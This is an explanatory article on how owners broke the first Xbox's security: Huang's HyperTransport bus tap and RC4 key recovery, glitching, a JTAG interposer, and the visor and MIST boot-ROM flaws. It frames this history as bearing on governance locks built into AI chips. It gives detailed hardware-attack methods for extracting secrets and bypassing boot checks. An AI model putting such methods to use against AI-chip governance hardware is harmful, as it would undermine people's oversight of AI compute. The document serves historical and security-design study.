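# How owners extracted the secrets of game consoles, and what it suggests about locks on AI chips

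## What a console keeps from its owner, and how an owner can reach it

A video game console is a computer whose maker has set it up to run only approved software. The buyer owns the machine, keeps it at home and can open the case with a screwdriver, but it contains keys and code that the maker wants to keep secret from the buyer. Since Microsoft released the first Xbox in 2001, owners have extracted many of those secrets or found ways around the checks that rely on them, and makers have responded with new chips, new keys and software updates. This history has some bearing on governance hardware, meaning features built into AI chips to verify or limit how, where or by whom the chips are used, because those chips would also sit in buildings that belong to the people they restrict.

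PC security protects the owner from outside threats, but on a console the owner is the threat, as Tony Chen of Microsoft explained in a talk that 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises.

### Why makers lock consoles, and what owners want from them

The oldest motive for locking a console is money. In the late 1970s Atari sold its console at a loss and recovered the money on cartridges, according to Mailland's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*. Microsoft did much the same with the Xbox. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, estimated in a set of conference slides (*Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, 2002) that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console, made about $7 on each game from an outside publisher and three to four times that on its own games, and so had to sell about 20 games per console to break even. With one Microsoft game for every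 two from outside, those figures average $12 to $14 a game, so 20 games would more than cover even a $200 loss. These are an outsider's estimates, but whatever the exact loss, Microsoft bore all of it when an owner bought an Xbox as a cheap PC and never bought a game.

A lock also gives the maker control over who may publish. Nintendo used its lock in the 1980s to impose terms on publishers. According to *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), a licensed publisher could release at most five new games a year, could not license those games for rival systems for two years, and had to buy the finished cartridges of its games from Nintendo. A lock is also meant to prevent copying, which reduces sales for the maker and the publishers, and cheating, which spoils online play for other players.

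The subsidy may matter less now than it did in 2001. In June 2026, Sony said it wanted to avoid significant losses on hardware (Lowry, 2026, *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"*). Valve, which sells an open gaming PC called the Steam Machine, argues that firms sell hardware below cost in order to build a closed system (PC Gamer, *Valve says it isn't subsidizing the Steam Machine's $1,050 price*). Valve has an interest in making this argument, since the Steam Machine costs almost twice as much as a PlayStation 5 of similar performance. But even a maker that breaks even on hardware still has reasons to prevent copying and to charge publishers for access.

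Owners have wanted different things from their consoles. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005), written by a member of a group that put the free operating system Linux on the Xbox, separates three aims: using the machine as an ordinary Linux computer, running home-made software such as media players, and playing copied games. Microsoft blocked all three with one rule, that the Xbox would run only Microsoft-approved software on its original medium. Hobbyists with no interest in piracy therefore had to defeat the same lock as the pirates, and whatever they published helped both groups.

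Steil thought this tripled the number of attackers. He pointed out that Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and that Linux developers left that console alone. The comparison is weak evidence at best. Steil had a stake in it, and he allowed that the Xbox might have had the weakest protection of its generation. Owners also bypassed the PlayStation 2's checks with modchips, small circuits fitted to the console.

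### From power-on to the game

A locked console starts in stages.

1. The processor powers up and fetches its first instruction from a fixed address. That address leads to the boot ROM, the first code the processor runs, which the manufacturer fixes in silicon and nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM copies a second program, the bootloader, out of a flash memory chip and checks it.
2. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and checks that.
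3. The kernel starts the rest of the system and, when the owner inserts a disc, checks the game before running it.

Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust, in which each piece of code checks the next before running it. The first link is the boot ROM, called the root of trust, which nothing else checks.

Starting directly from flash is unsafe because an owner can swap the flash chip for another, attach a second chip that overrides it, or rewrite its contents, as Steil explains. Microsoft's engineers later came to distrust the hard disk and working memory too, according to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). Putting everything in the boot ROM is no better, since space there is expensive and a mistake can't be fixed for the life of the unit. The first Xbox's boot ROM had 512 bytes, too little for code that checks a whole kernel, so the console used a separate bootloader.

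An attacker gains more by breaking an earlier link, because code that is already running controls whatever comes after it. An owner who takes over at the boot ROM can alter the bootloader, the kernel and every game. If the attack starts inside a game, the owner has to repeat it after each restart, unless another flaw makes the change permanent.

The chain also covers only what the console loads. In *Security*, a university lecture on the Xbox, Witchel notes that a good starting state is often not enough to keep a system secure while it runs. An approved game may pass every check and still have a bug in how it reads saved files, which an attacker can exploit with a doctored save file to take control of the game. Prado describes several such cases on the Xbox and the Nintendo Wii in *Breaking the console*.

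### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles the code in flash, so an owner who reads out the chip sees only scrambled data. This gives some protection, because readable code shows how the checks work and where the mistakes are. But the console has to decrypt the code to run it, so it must contain the key. With a symmetric cipher, the compact kind that suits a small boot ROM, the same key encrypts and decrypts. Anyone who extracts it can encrypt their own program, and the console will decrypt that program exactly as it decrypts the maker's. Huang wrote in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002), a memo that preceded the slides, that anyone who held the Xbox's key and knew the short marker value at the end of its bootloader could write a new bootloader.

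With some ciphers, an attacker can change encrypted code without knowing the key. A stream cipher combines each byte of code *p* with a byte of key material *k* to give the stored byte *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. An attacker who knows *p* and wants to replace it with *q* can store *c* ⊕ *p* ⊕ *q*, which the console will decrypt to *q*. The neighbouring bytes still decrypt as before, so a check on only the last few bytes does not detect a change made earlier in the code.

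A hash is a short fingerprint of data that should change if the data change, so it can be used to detect tampering. The boot ROM can store the expected hash of the bootloader, compute the actual one at each start and stop if the two differ. The stored hash doesn't need to be secret, because if the hash function is sound, knowing the hash does not help anyone construct a different program that matches it. But a hash fixed in silicon matches only one version of the bootloader, so the maker cannot ship an improved version without making new chips.

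Digital signatures remove that drawback. The maker hashes each new release and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the maker's premises. The console holds only the matching public key. At start-up it hashes the code it has loaded and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. An owner who reads the public key out of the chip still cannot sign code, because the key can only verify signatures. The maker must stop the owner from *replacing* the public key, which is a reason to keep it in the boot ROM. But the code to check signatures takes up space, and Steil reckoned that code for RSA, a standard signature method, could not fit into the Xbox's 512 bytes.

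Huang recommended signatures for the Xbox but acknowledged that they do not stop an owner from reading decrypted code as it moves around the machine. They also do not help if someone changes the code in memory after the signature check, or forces a false first instruction onto the wires so that the processor never reaches the check.

### Where the wires run

Both of those attacks depend on the physical layout. In a PC of around 2001, and so in the first Xbox, the processor does not connect directly to everything else. A support chip called the northbridge links processor, memory and graphics, and a second, the southbridge, links slower devices, as Copetti, in *Xbox Architecture*, sets out. The wires that carry data between chips form buses. Huang mapped the ones an owner might want to read:

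| Bus | Data lines | Clock | What it carries at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to northbridge | 64 | 133 MHz | Instructions on their way to the processor |
| Northbridge to memory | 128 | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Code and data that the processor keeps in memory |
| Northbridge to southbridge | 8 each way | 200 MHz, two transfers per cycle | Anything the processor fetches from the southbridge or from flash |
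| Southbridge to flash chip | 8 | below 10 MHz | The stored, mostly encrypted, bootloader and kernel |

A bus with more lines needs more soldered connections, and a faster bus needs better recording equipment. The slow, narrow bus to the flash chip is the easiest to record, but encryption also leaves the least readable data there. A maker can keep the boot ROM's contents off all these buses by putting the ROM inside the processor. Microsoft wanted a cheap standard processor and put the boot ROM in the southbridge, so its contents had to cross two buses at every start.

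### Three routes past the lock

An owner can read a bus with a bus tap, a device that attaches to the wires and records the signals on them. An owner can also use an interposer, a small board that sits between a chip or memory module and its socket or pads and can change signals as well as read them. Reading a bus can reveal information, most importantly keys and code, which the owner can then copy and publish, but it can't reveal a secret that never leaves a chip.

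An owner who finds no secret to read can still try glitching, or fault injection, which means briefly disturbing a power, clock, reset or data line to make a chip miscompute. However strong the mathematics behind it, a signature check ends in a simple decision to continue if the result is good or stop if it is bad. A disturbance at that moment can make the processor skip the decision or get it wrong. The timing has to be precise and most attempts may fail, but the owner usually only has to restart the console to try again. In 2002, Huang listed disturbances of the supply voltage among the attacks that would remain possible if Microsoft moved the boot ROM into the processor. A glitch that lets the owner dump a key has a more lasting effect than one that only skips a check, which lasts until the console is switched off, so owners need a modchip to repeat it at every start, as they did on the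 Xbox 360.

The remaining route is to exploit a mistake in the boot code. Prado gives the Nintendo Switch as an example. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in its boot ROM that let an owner take control by sending an oversized USB message before any signature check had run. Owners needed a piece of wire and a USB connection. A maker can repair a faulty kernel or game with an update, but it cannot rewrite the boot ROM in consoles it has already sold, so Nintendo could remove the flaw only from later hardware.

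### One secret for every unit, or one for each

How many consoles one extraction compromises depends on the type of secret. A shared secret is a key or code that is the same in every unit sold, while a per-device key differs in each unit. Suppose a maker has sold a million consoles, and a skilled person needs ten hours to read the key out of one. Those ten hours yield the key to all million consoles if it is shared, but extracting a million per-device keys would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 people working full time for a year.

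Every Xbox held the same secret, so one extraction applied to every console, as Huang notes in his slides. Coffee (2002), in the June trade-press column *GeekSpeak*, called for a different key for every home. Individual keys are harder to manufacture than a shared one because every chip from the same production mask contains the same boot ROM. They need something like fuses, which are one-time-writable bits that the factory sets unit by unit, and any data encrypted under such a key must match its own console.

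Per-device keys also protect less than they seem to. They don't protect what all units share, so an owner who opens one console can study the kernel, find a flaw in it and publish a method that works on the rest. An attacker also may not need the key. Each Xbox had its own hard disk password, but Steil describes how owners let the console unlock the disk and then, with the power still on, moved the cable to a PC.

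### Locks before 2001

The Atari 2600 of 1977 had no lock and would run any cartridge that fitted. Nintendo's NES, which reached North America in 1985, had a chip in the console and a matching one in each licensed cartridge. Both ran the same secret program, and the console kept resetting itself if their outputs diverged. According to Rader's opinion, Atari Games tried and failed in 1986 to work out the program by monitoring the signals between the chips, failed again after peeling the chips layer by layer under a microscope, and in 1988 got the code from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to be a defendant in a lawsuit. Other publishers used a cruder method, disabling the lock chip with a voltage spike, an early form of glitching. Sony's PlayStation of 1994 checked for a code on the disc that ordinary CD burners could not reproduce, as the High Court of Australia's *Stevens v Kabushiki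 Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005) records. Modchips sent the console that code whatever the disc contained. Hackaday's *Burning Your Own PS1 Modchip Is Easy* (2020) points out that this let the console run copies, home-made software and foreign games. Modchip prices fell after someone published the source code for one in 1997, according to the PS1 Developer wiki's *Modchips*. Owners could also do without a chip by starting with a genuine disc and swapping in a copy after the check, because the PlayStation verified the disc but not the program on it. The Xbox was among the first major home consoles to verify the program.

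## Reading the first Xbox's boot code off a bus, 2001–2002

Microsoft put the Xbox on sale in November 2001, and by February 2002 Andrew Huang had its secret decryption key. He soldered a small home-made circuit board to the bus, the wires between two chips, and recorded what crossed it at start-up. The console sent its key over the bus unencrypted, so he did not have to break the cipher or exploit a programming mistake. Microsoft's engineers had believed the bus was too fast to record.

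### What Microsoft hid, and where

The boot ROM was a block of 512 bytes inside the southbridge, a chip that Nvidia designed for Microsoft. Huang's memo of May 2002 gives its tasks in order. It set up the support chips, switched on the processor's caches (small, fast memories inside the processor), decrypted the bootloader from the flash chip, checked the result and jumped to it. Huang's nickname is bunnie, and his running web notes, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, list the addresses where the main parts began. Counted from the start of the block, they come out like this:

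| Starts at byte | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Routine that sets up the support chips by following a table of commands in flash |
| 210 | Instructions that switch on the caches |
| 221 | Decryption routine for a cipher called RC4 |
| 421 | The 16-byte RC4 key |
| 496 | The first instruction the processor runs |

RC4 is a stream cipher, so whoever held the 16 bytes at position 421 could both read the bootloader and encrypt a new one.

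Microsoft kept the key out of main memory, so an owner who recorded the memory bus would not find it. According to Steil, the console also switched off the boot ROM once the bootloader took over, so that programs started later could not read it. But at every start the key crossed two buses in readable form, first the link between the southbridge and northbridge, which used an open standard called HyperTransport, and then the processor's own bus. Steil reports that a former Microsoft employee confirmed the company designed it this way because it thought nobody would be able to record HyperTransport.

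Cost also favoured the southbridge. In his 2003 book *Hacking the Xbox*, Huang estimated that adding a boot ROM to a Pentium III would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars for the production masks alone, plus a good deal of engineering. Nvidia was already making a custom chipset for the Xbox, so putting the ROM there added little to the cost. Huang also repeated a rumour that Microsoft switched from an AMD processor to an Intel one at the last minute, which it could hardly have done if the boot code had been inside the processor.

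### The code that did nothing

Huang received his first Xbox in late November 2001. He unsoldered the flash chip, read out its contents and fitted a socket in its place so he could swap in altered versions. The chip held four identical copies of a 256-kilobyte image. Most of the image looked encrypted, but the top 512 bytes, where an Intel processor starts executing, contained readable code.

That code looked like an ordinary start-up program. It worked through a table of set-up commands and then decrypted a block of data with a cipher resembling RC4. When Huang rewrote the cipher in C and ran it on the data, he got noise. Many of the commands in the table made no sense either. Other hackers working on the same image had the same trouble, so a copying error was unlikely. They suggested that the board might scramble some of the address or data lines, that a second processor might handle the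 start-up, or that the true boot code might be inside the main processor or the chipset.

Another hacker noticed that an Xbox still started after someone had changed the first instruction in flash. If the processor had been running that instruction, it should have crashed. Further experiments showed that large regions of the flash could be nonsense without any effect. In his web notes, bunnie describes filling the top 512 bytes of all four copies with instructions that do nothing, after which the console started as usual. Some other chip was therefore supplying its own 512 bytes in place of the flash contents whenever the processor read those addresses, an arrangement called an overlay.

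The hackers searched for the chip by elimination. The Xbox has a small controller that stays on whenever the console has mains power, but it sent no traffic in the first second after start-up, and the decryption must have finished by then. No other chip on the board seemed powerful or busy enough to be a separate security processor. The main processor was unlikely because altering a Pentium would have been expensive, which left the two halves of the chipset.

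In his memo, Huang calls the readable code a decoy, "cleverly designed" to frustrate people like him. Steil says it was a very old version of the boot code that Microsoft's build tools had added to the flash image by accident, and that nobody noticed before the consoles shipped. He cites no source, but his account explains the details better. The last 16 bytes matched the real boot ROM exactly, and the rest of the code could not handle the current command table, as one would expect of an outdated version. If Steil is right, Microsoft was lucky that the build tools didn't add the current version, because anyone who read the flash chip would then have found the key.

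### Five ways to read 512 bytes

Huang considered five ways of getting at the hidden code, and rejected four of them.

Bunnie and his girlfriend dissolved the packages of the southbridge, the northbridge and the processor in hot acid to examine the silicon. He hoped to find the boot code in the top metal layers, which are coarse enough to see with an ordinary microscope and cheapest to change if the code contains a mistake, but it wasn't there. The transistors underneath measured about 150 nanometres, a third of the wavelength of blue light, so reading the lower layers would have required an electron microscope and equipment for stripping the chip layer by layer. According to his notes, a specialist firm would have charged around $10,000.

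Attacking the circuit board is cheaper than attacking the chip on other devices too. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, reports that the features an attacker must reach are a hundred to a million times larger on a board than on a chip. A board is also easier to understand because it has tens to thousands of components, while a chip may have over a billion transistors.

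Another possibility was the processor's debug port, which follows a standard called JTAG. Engineers use such ports to read and set the state of a chip's pins, and on many processors to step through a program one instruction at a time. Microsoft had disabled the port by wiring its reset pin to ground underneath the processor. A hole in the copper nearby suggested that someone had removed the normal connection late in the design. Freeing the pin seemed to require removing the processor and refitting it in a socket, which Huang estimated would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. He would also have had to work out most of the port's commands, which Intel kept secret.

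To connect to the memory bus's 128 data lines, he would have needed four adapters at about $600 each, and he suspected, correctly, that the key might never appear there. The processor bus carried the key, but it had 64 data lines and about fifty others. A special socket for tapping it cost many thousands of dollars, and the alternative was to solder nearly a hundred short wires by hand without disturbing the signals or ruining the board.

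The boot code travelled from the southbridge to the northbridge, and HyperTransport used only ten signals in that direction. Eight carried data, one was the clock, and one was a control signal that distinguished commands from data. Each signal used a pair of wires, which made 20 connections. The board's designers laid out the wires in parallel, evenly spaced, and printed labels beside the clock and control lines.

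The obstacle was the speed of the bus, which made two transfers per cycle of a 200 MHz clock and so carried 400 million bytes a second. Huang had at first feared that the clock would be twice as fast, and after measuring it he wrote in his notes that 200 MHz was "so slow, it's almost DC", meaning a current that never changes. He still could not use commercial equipment, because an analyser for HyperTransport cost more than $25,000, needed a high-end recorder, and would only plug into a board designed to accept it.

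### Building the bus tap

Huang made his own analyser from two boards. The first tapped the bus and held little besides an inexpensive Texas Instruments converter chip and its power supply. The chip could read HyperTransport's signals because they are electrically close to those of a common standard for flat-panel displays. He already had the second board, which he had designed for his doctoral thesis on supercomputers. It held an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

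The wires on the Xbox's motherboard were about 0.15 mm wide and spaced about 0.3 mm apart, centre to centre. Huang measured them with a digital caliper, printed a matching pattern on paper at full size and corrected it by hand against the real board. An online manufacturer made two copies of the tap board in five days for $33 each. Huang then shaped one edge of the tap board on a belt sander so that it would clear nearby components and sit at a slight angle.

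To attach the tap board, he sanded the protective coating off the motherboard's wires with fine sandpaper and tacked the board down with a thin wire. He aligned it under a microscope and fixed it with epoxy. Once the epoxy had set, he removed the wire and soldered each connection. The joint was strong enough for him to lift the whole Xbox by the tap board. The converter had to sit close to the bus because a long cable would have weakened the signals and caused reflections that could stop the console working.

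According to its data sheet, the FPGA was too slow. Huang ran it beyond its rated speed, which is often possible because manufacturers leave a safety margin. He placed the most time-critical circuits by hand and adjusted the delay on each line until the recording matched what he saw on an oscilloscope. The FPGA then spread the incoming data over 32 lines at 100 MHz, which carried the same 400 million bytes a second at a slower clock rate. It stored the data with time stamps and could leave out the zeros that filled the bus when it was idle. The FPGA's memory held only a short stretch of data, but the console fetched the same code at every start, so Huang could restart the console, begin recording a little later and join the pieces.

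### From a recording to a key

Huang could not read the raw recording at first because he did not know which wire carried which bit, or which wire of each pair was positive. He worked out the polarity by watching the idle bus, where every line should have read 0. Any line that read 1 had its two wires reversed.

The order of the eight lines took more work to find, since they can be arranged in 40,320 ways. Shuffling the bits of a byte does not change how many of them are 1s, so Huang counted the 1s in each recorded byte and looked for the same sequence of counts in the flash contents, which he already had in full. He soon found a match because some of the earliest traffic was set-up data from flash. A short program then rearranged the columns of recorded bits until the recorded bytes matched the flash bytes.

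He also lost some time because the bus reset twice, once when the power came on and again after the boot code had set up the support chips. The second reset made his recorder start over, so he saw only encrypted data and a few scraps of code. He found the cause with an oscilloscope and changed the recorder's trigger to respond only to the first reset pulse.

Huang next had to separate boot ROM code from everything else that crossed the bus. To rule out ordinary flash data, he searched the flash contents for the first word of each captured block. Any block without a match was probably secret code. He could ignore about the first 24 million bus cycles because the processor had its caches off and was repeatedly fetching the set-up routine. Once the caches were on, it fetched code in blocks of 16 or 32 bytes.

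The recording contained no addresses, because those travelled from the northbridge to the southbridge and he had tapped only the other direction. In February he used the old boot code in flash as a template to work out where each block belonged. This leftover code, which Microsoft may or may not have planted, had misled everyone in December, but its last 16 bytes matched those of the real boot code and gave him a place to start.

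The assembled pieces showed that the boot ROM used RC4 with a 128-bit key, but not which bytes were the key. The key had arrived in blocks that also contained code he could not yet place.

With the complete boot ROM in the right order, finding the key would have been easy. A 16-byte key inside a 512-byte block can start at any of 512 − 16 + 1 = 497 positions, so there would be only 497 candidates to test. Someone guessing without the ROM would face 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Huang's memo mentions distributed.net, a volunteer project that was then testing over 100 billion keys a second against a different cipher. At 100 billion a second, trying all 2^128 keys would take about 10^20 years.

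Huang did not have those 512 bytes in order when he ran his search, so he tried every run of 16 consecutive bytes in the entire recording as the key. This took tens of thousands of trial decryptions, which a PC could still do easily. The search could work only if the key's 16 bytes had been recorded in order and without gaps, and he thought it should never have worked.

To recognise the right key, the program decrypted the data from flash with each candidate and counted how often each of the 256 possible byte values appeared in the result. A wrong key produces nearly random data, in which all the values are about equally common, whereas in real program code some values appear far more often than others.

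Huang finished the program at about five in the morning and ran it once before going to bed. It found a single hit, at position 8,745 in the recording, with an average count of 96 and a lowest count of 5. The average is the 24,576 bytes of encrypted bootloader divided by the 256 possible byte values. In random data of that length, the rarest value would normally appear around 70 times, so a count of 5 was very unlikely to be chance. The decrypted output looked like valid code.

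A few days later he had pieced together the whole boot ROM, which had mistakes of its own, including a check that failed to detect altered code. The Register (2003) reported that he published his memo only in late May, after Microsoft gave permission in talks that a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped conduct.

### What it cost

Huang estimated that the work cost about $50 a board and took three weeks of spare time, including five days waiting for the boards to arrive. The cost does not include the FPGA board from his thesis, the microscope, the soldering equipment or the value of his skill. Steil points out that Huang could also use an excellent hardware laboratory at MIT.

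Huang estimated in his conference slides that a tap designed from scratch, with a newer FPGA mounted directly on it, would cost $50 to $100. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the $25,000 analyser, which still cost at least 250 times as much. Tools would add to the cost of the tap, but an electronics student might well have access to them already.

Microsoft's engineers may have been roughly right about hobbyists with shop-bought equipment, but they seem not to have allowed for cheap FPGAs and for companies that would make a custom circuit board within a week. Huang cited both in the memo's abstract as the reason a fast bus is not enough security by itself.

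### What Huang recommended

His main advice was to trust no bus and to check the bootloader with a digital signature. He suggested keeping Microsoft's private key inside a machine so that no employee ever saw it. The longer boot ROM would have taken up more of the southbridge's silicon.

Huang also explained how an owner could bypass the signature check by forcing a false first instruction onto the bus. The chip that drives a HyperTransport wire pushes a small, fixed current into it, which a second driver can cancel with a larger current. An owner could use this to change one byte, the destination of the processor's first jump, and send the processor straight to their own code. The byte probably arrived a fixed number of clock cycles after reset, so a simple timer would be enough to target it. In his slides, Huang therefore suggested moving the boot ROM into the processor, which would make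 this attack extremely difficult.

Some of Huang's other suggestions were cheap to implement. Microsoft had left test points on the underside of the motherboard for every pin of the flash chip, because the factory needed to find faults quickly. An owner could press a rig of spring-loaded pins against them and reprogram the console without soldering. Huang proposed spraying a coating over the board after testing, though this would make repairs harder. He also proposed that the console repeatedly hash the critical code in memory to detect changes made after the signature check.

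He was cautious about encrypting the bus, the obvious defence against tapping. He had found that the link between the northbridge and southbridge was active well under 10 per cent of the time. Good encryption makes traffic look random even when there is nothing to send, so activity would approach 100 per cent and the power needed to drive the bus would rise more than tenfold. Encryption also delays each transfer. Errors become more serious because one wrong bit can corrupt a large block of data, and with a stream cipher the corruption continues until the two ends resynchronise.

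Two decades later, Harrison and colleagues were much more favourable to encryption. They advise designers to start with it wherever both chips can run cryptographic protocols. Each chip should confirm the other's identity, then encrypt what it sends and verify what it receives. Someone who taps the wires then learns nothing useful and has to attack the chips themselves, which is far more expensive. Commercial hardware now supports such designs, which weakens Huang's objection, although encryption still takes some time and power. It can't protect connections such as power supplies and push-buttons, which cannot run a protocol. An attacker can still disturb those, and Harrison and colleagues leave the designer to add other defences, such as repeating important checks after random delays.

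### The debug port again, in 2023

In August 2023 Markus Gaasedelen of the security firm RET2 published a test of the JTAG approach Huang had turned down. By then there was no practical reason to extract the boot ROM again. Gaasedelen did it partly out of nostalgia and partly because a working debug port would let people study the console from its first instruction.

He began by designing an interposer to fit between the processor and the motherboard. Most of the processor's signals passed straight through it. The debug signals, including the reset pin that Microsoft had grounded, went to the type of connector Intel had specified for debugging equipment. Five boards cost $20, plus $20 for shipping and $15 for one connector. The boards arrived eight days after he ordered them.

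He bought an old debugger that already used Intel's secret commands, so he did not have to work them out. Two American companies had sold such equipment to PC manufacturers in the early 2000s for $9,000 to over $40,000. By 2023 the few units that came up for sale went for little more than $25 to $75. At those prices, a debugger, the boards, shipping and one connector cost between $80 and $130 in total. He also needed a soldering station for chips of this type, and he had some spare Xbox processors.

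The interposer was hard to fit. It connected to the motherboard through one grid of tiny solder balls and to the processor through another, and Gaasedelen had to line up the top grid by eye, then melt both in a single pass. The console then started normally, but it kept resetting when the debugger was connected. The resets came from the small always-on controller that the hackers of 2001 had ruled out as the source of the boot code. It resets the console unless the processor passes a set of integrity checks within about 200 milliseconds of starting, which a processor halted by a debugger can't do. Gaasedelen wired in an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist microcontroller board, to send the correct responses instead.

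The debugger then connected at the processor's first instruction, and after a few more resets he copied all 512 bytes. To use the debugger on a running system, he also had to find and disable a safeguard in the southbridge that forced a reset a few seconds after any abnormal start.

The debugger's price had dropped by a factor of at least 120, mostly because hardly anyone still needs to debug a Pentium III, so the drop is a poor guide to how quickly attacks get cheaper in general. Circuit board prices are a better guide. Huang paid $33 for a two-layer board in 2002, and Gaasedelen paid $4 each for four-layer ones, or $8 with shipping. Gaasedelen could also draw on two decades of other people's research on the Xbox, while the console's defences had not changed since Microsoft built them.

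The test also suggests that the grounded pin was a weaker barrier than it seemed in 2002. Huang had assumed that he would need to reverse-engineer Intel's commands, but debuggers that used them were already on the market. A company or well-funded piracy group with $9,000 and a way to obtain one of these debuggers could probably have read the boot ROM through the debug port that year.

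## What the extracted code revealed, 2002–2005

Huang's bus tap gave hackers the whole 512-byte boot ROM, including a decryption key. The code was more useful than the key, which Microsoft could change in later consoles. People who read the code saw that its main check detected almost nothing, and then found two mistakes that let an owner take over an Xbox without the key. Microsoft released a new boot ROM with a new key in August 2002. By mid-October hackers had read that one too and found a flaw in its new check.

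### A check on four bytes

The boot ROM decrypted the 24,576-byte bootloader one byte at a time, then compared a single four-byte value near its end with a constant, according to xboxdevwiki's *Boot Process*. If the two matched, the processor jumped to the bootloader.

Microsoft meant this comparison to work as a hash of the whole bootloader. Steil explains that this would work with a cipher that feeds each decrypted byte into the key material for the bytes that follow. A change anywhere would then garble everything after it, so a correct ending would suggest that the rest is correct too. RC4 is a stream cipher without this feedback, so the 24,000 bytes before the ending can be changed without the check failing.

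A four-byte program, written here in hexadecimal (two digits from 0 to F for each byte), shows the difference. The console checks only the last byte, 40, and an attacker wants to change the second byte from 20 to 21. Without feedback, the console combines each stored byte with a key byte using the ⊕ operation. With feedback, it also combines the result with the previous decrypted byte.

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 (checked) |
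|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Key bytes | A5 | 3C | 71 | 0F |
| No feedback: stored bytes | B5 | 1C | 41 | 4F |
| No feedback: after tampering | B5 | 1D | 41 | 4F |
| No feedback: decrypted | 10 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| Feedback: stored bytes | B5 | 0C | 61 | 7F |
| Feedback: after tampering | B5 | 0D | 61 | 7F |
| Feedback: decrypted | 10 | 21 | 31 | 41 |

Without feedback the last byte is still 40 and the altered program passes, but with feedback it becomes 41 and the console stops. This feedback rule is too simple for real use, because an attacker could restore the last byte to 40 by changing the third stored byte from 61 to 60. A real cipher has to mix the bytes much more thoroughly.

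Microsoft seems to have started with a suitable cipher. According to Steil, the leftover boot code in the flash chip used RC5, which did feed its output back, and Microsoft later replaced it with RC4 without realizing that the check depended on the feedback. Huang theorized that the engineers switched to the most closely related cipher because RC5 was unfinished and Microsoft was not supposed to have it.

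Keeping RC5 would have helped only while the key stayed secret, because anyone who had the key could still have encrypted a new bootloader with the right ending.

An attacker might have been able to exploit RC4 without the key. Huang pointed out that some processor instructions are one byte long, so trying all 256 values of an encrypted byte would produce every such instruction at that position. Doing this for a kilobyte of code would take at most 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 attempts, or about three days for an automated rig restarting the console once a second. The aim would be to change the destination of a jump so that the processor ran the attacker's code.

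### Two ways in without the key

The Xbox Linux Project, which Steil led, wanted to replace Microsoft's start-up software with its own. It could have encrypted its own bootloader with the published key, but its developers did not want to put Microsoft's key in open-source code. They searched the boot ROM for another way to run their bootloader.

The most promising place to look was the table of set-up commands in flash. The console had to set up its memory before it could decrypt anything into it. This set-up was unusually complicated because Microsoft had bought cheap memory chips from Samsung, some of which were unstable at their rated speed. At each start, the Xbox tested its memory and lowered the speed until the test passed. Steil estimates in *The Hidden Boot Code of the Xbox* that complete set-up code for the chipset and memory would have taken more than 1,000 bytes, twice the size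 of the ROM.

Microsoft therefore wrote the set-up program in a small custom command language and stored it in flash, where it took up about 3,000 bytes. The ROM held only an interpreter for the 12 commands. Steil roughly estimated that the interpreter used 175 bytes, the processor's own set-up 145, and RC4 with its key 150, which left about 40 for checking the bootloader and handling failures. That was too little space to decrypt the set-up commands as well. Microsoft did not hash them either, because later versions of the hardware would need different commands. An owner who could rewrite the flash could therefore change the commands.

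Microsoft's engineers had expected this and restricted what the commands could do. The interpreter limited memory reads to the lowest 256 MB, so no command could copy out the ROM, which sat at the top of the address range. It also blocked the command that would switch the ROM off early. A hacker known only as visor found the first mistake in a further precaution, which applied when the bootloader failed its check.

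After a failed check, the code in the ROM had to hide the ROM as well as stop the processor. If it only stopped the processor, an owner could make the check fail on purpose, attach a device to the idle bus and read the ROM. If it hid the ROM first, the instruction to stop would be hidden too, and the processor would run whatever the owner had stored in flash at the same address. The engineers therefore put the hiding instruction in the last bytes of the address range. The processor would then try to move past the highest address, FFFFFFFF, which they expected to cause an error and halt it.

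AMD processors do halt there. On an Intel processor, the address counter wraps round to 00000000 and the processor keeps running. Address 0 is in ordinary memory, which the set-up commands could write to. Visor used them to place a jump to his own code there, then changed the bootloader's last four bytes so that the check would fail. The console hid its ROM, and the processor wrapped round to address 0 and followed the jump.

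AMD employees confirmed to the Linux developers that the two makes of processor differed in this way. Steil says that all the Xbox prototypes had AMD processors and that Microsoft switched to Intel at the last minute, which fits the rumour Huang had heard. Microsoft apparently never retested the failure code on the Intel processor.

Steil found the second mistake himself, in the code that blocked the early switch-off. The southbridge hides the ROM when the processor writes a certain value to the configuration address 80000880. The interpreter compared every configuration address with that number and, if they matched, removed the dangerous bit from the value. But the hardware ignores seven of the address's 32 bits, so 2^7 = 128 numbers refer to the same setting, and the interpreter checked for only one of them. An owner could write to C0000880 instead.

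This became known as the MIST flaw. The ROM disappeared while the processor was still running it, and the processor continued in the flash underneath. The hackers couldn't be sure where it would resume, so they filled the top 512 bytes of flash with instructions that do nothing and put a jump to their own code at the end. They also found that commands which wrote the address one byte at a time got past the check, and they kept this variant secret until 2005 in case Microsoft fixed the first. Steil thought the incomplete check had made their work easier, because anyone reading the code could see which operation Microsoft was trying to prevent.

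Neither method involved breaking the cipher. Huang thought that visor's method might therefore be legal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against bypassing copy protection, though he stressed the "might" because courts had hardly tested the law. Visor also described to him a way to read Microsoft's decrypted kernel without the key. An owner would start the console normally, replace the set-up commands with ones that copied memory to a slow bus, and reset the processor without cutting the power. The new commands would then run while the kernel was still in memory.

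### Version 1.1

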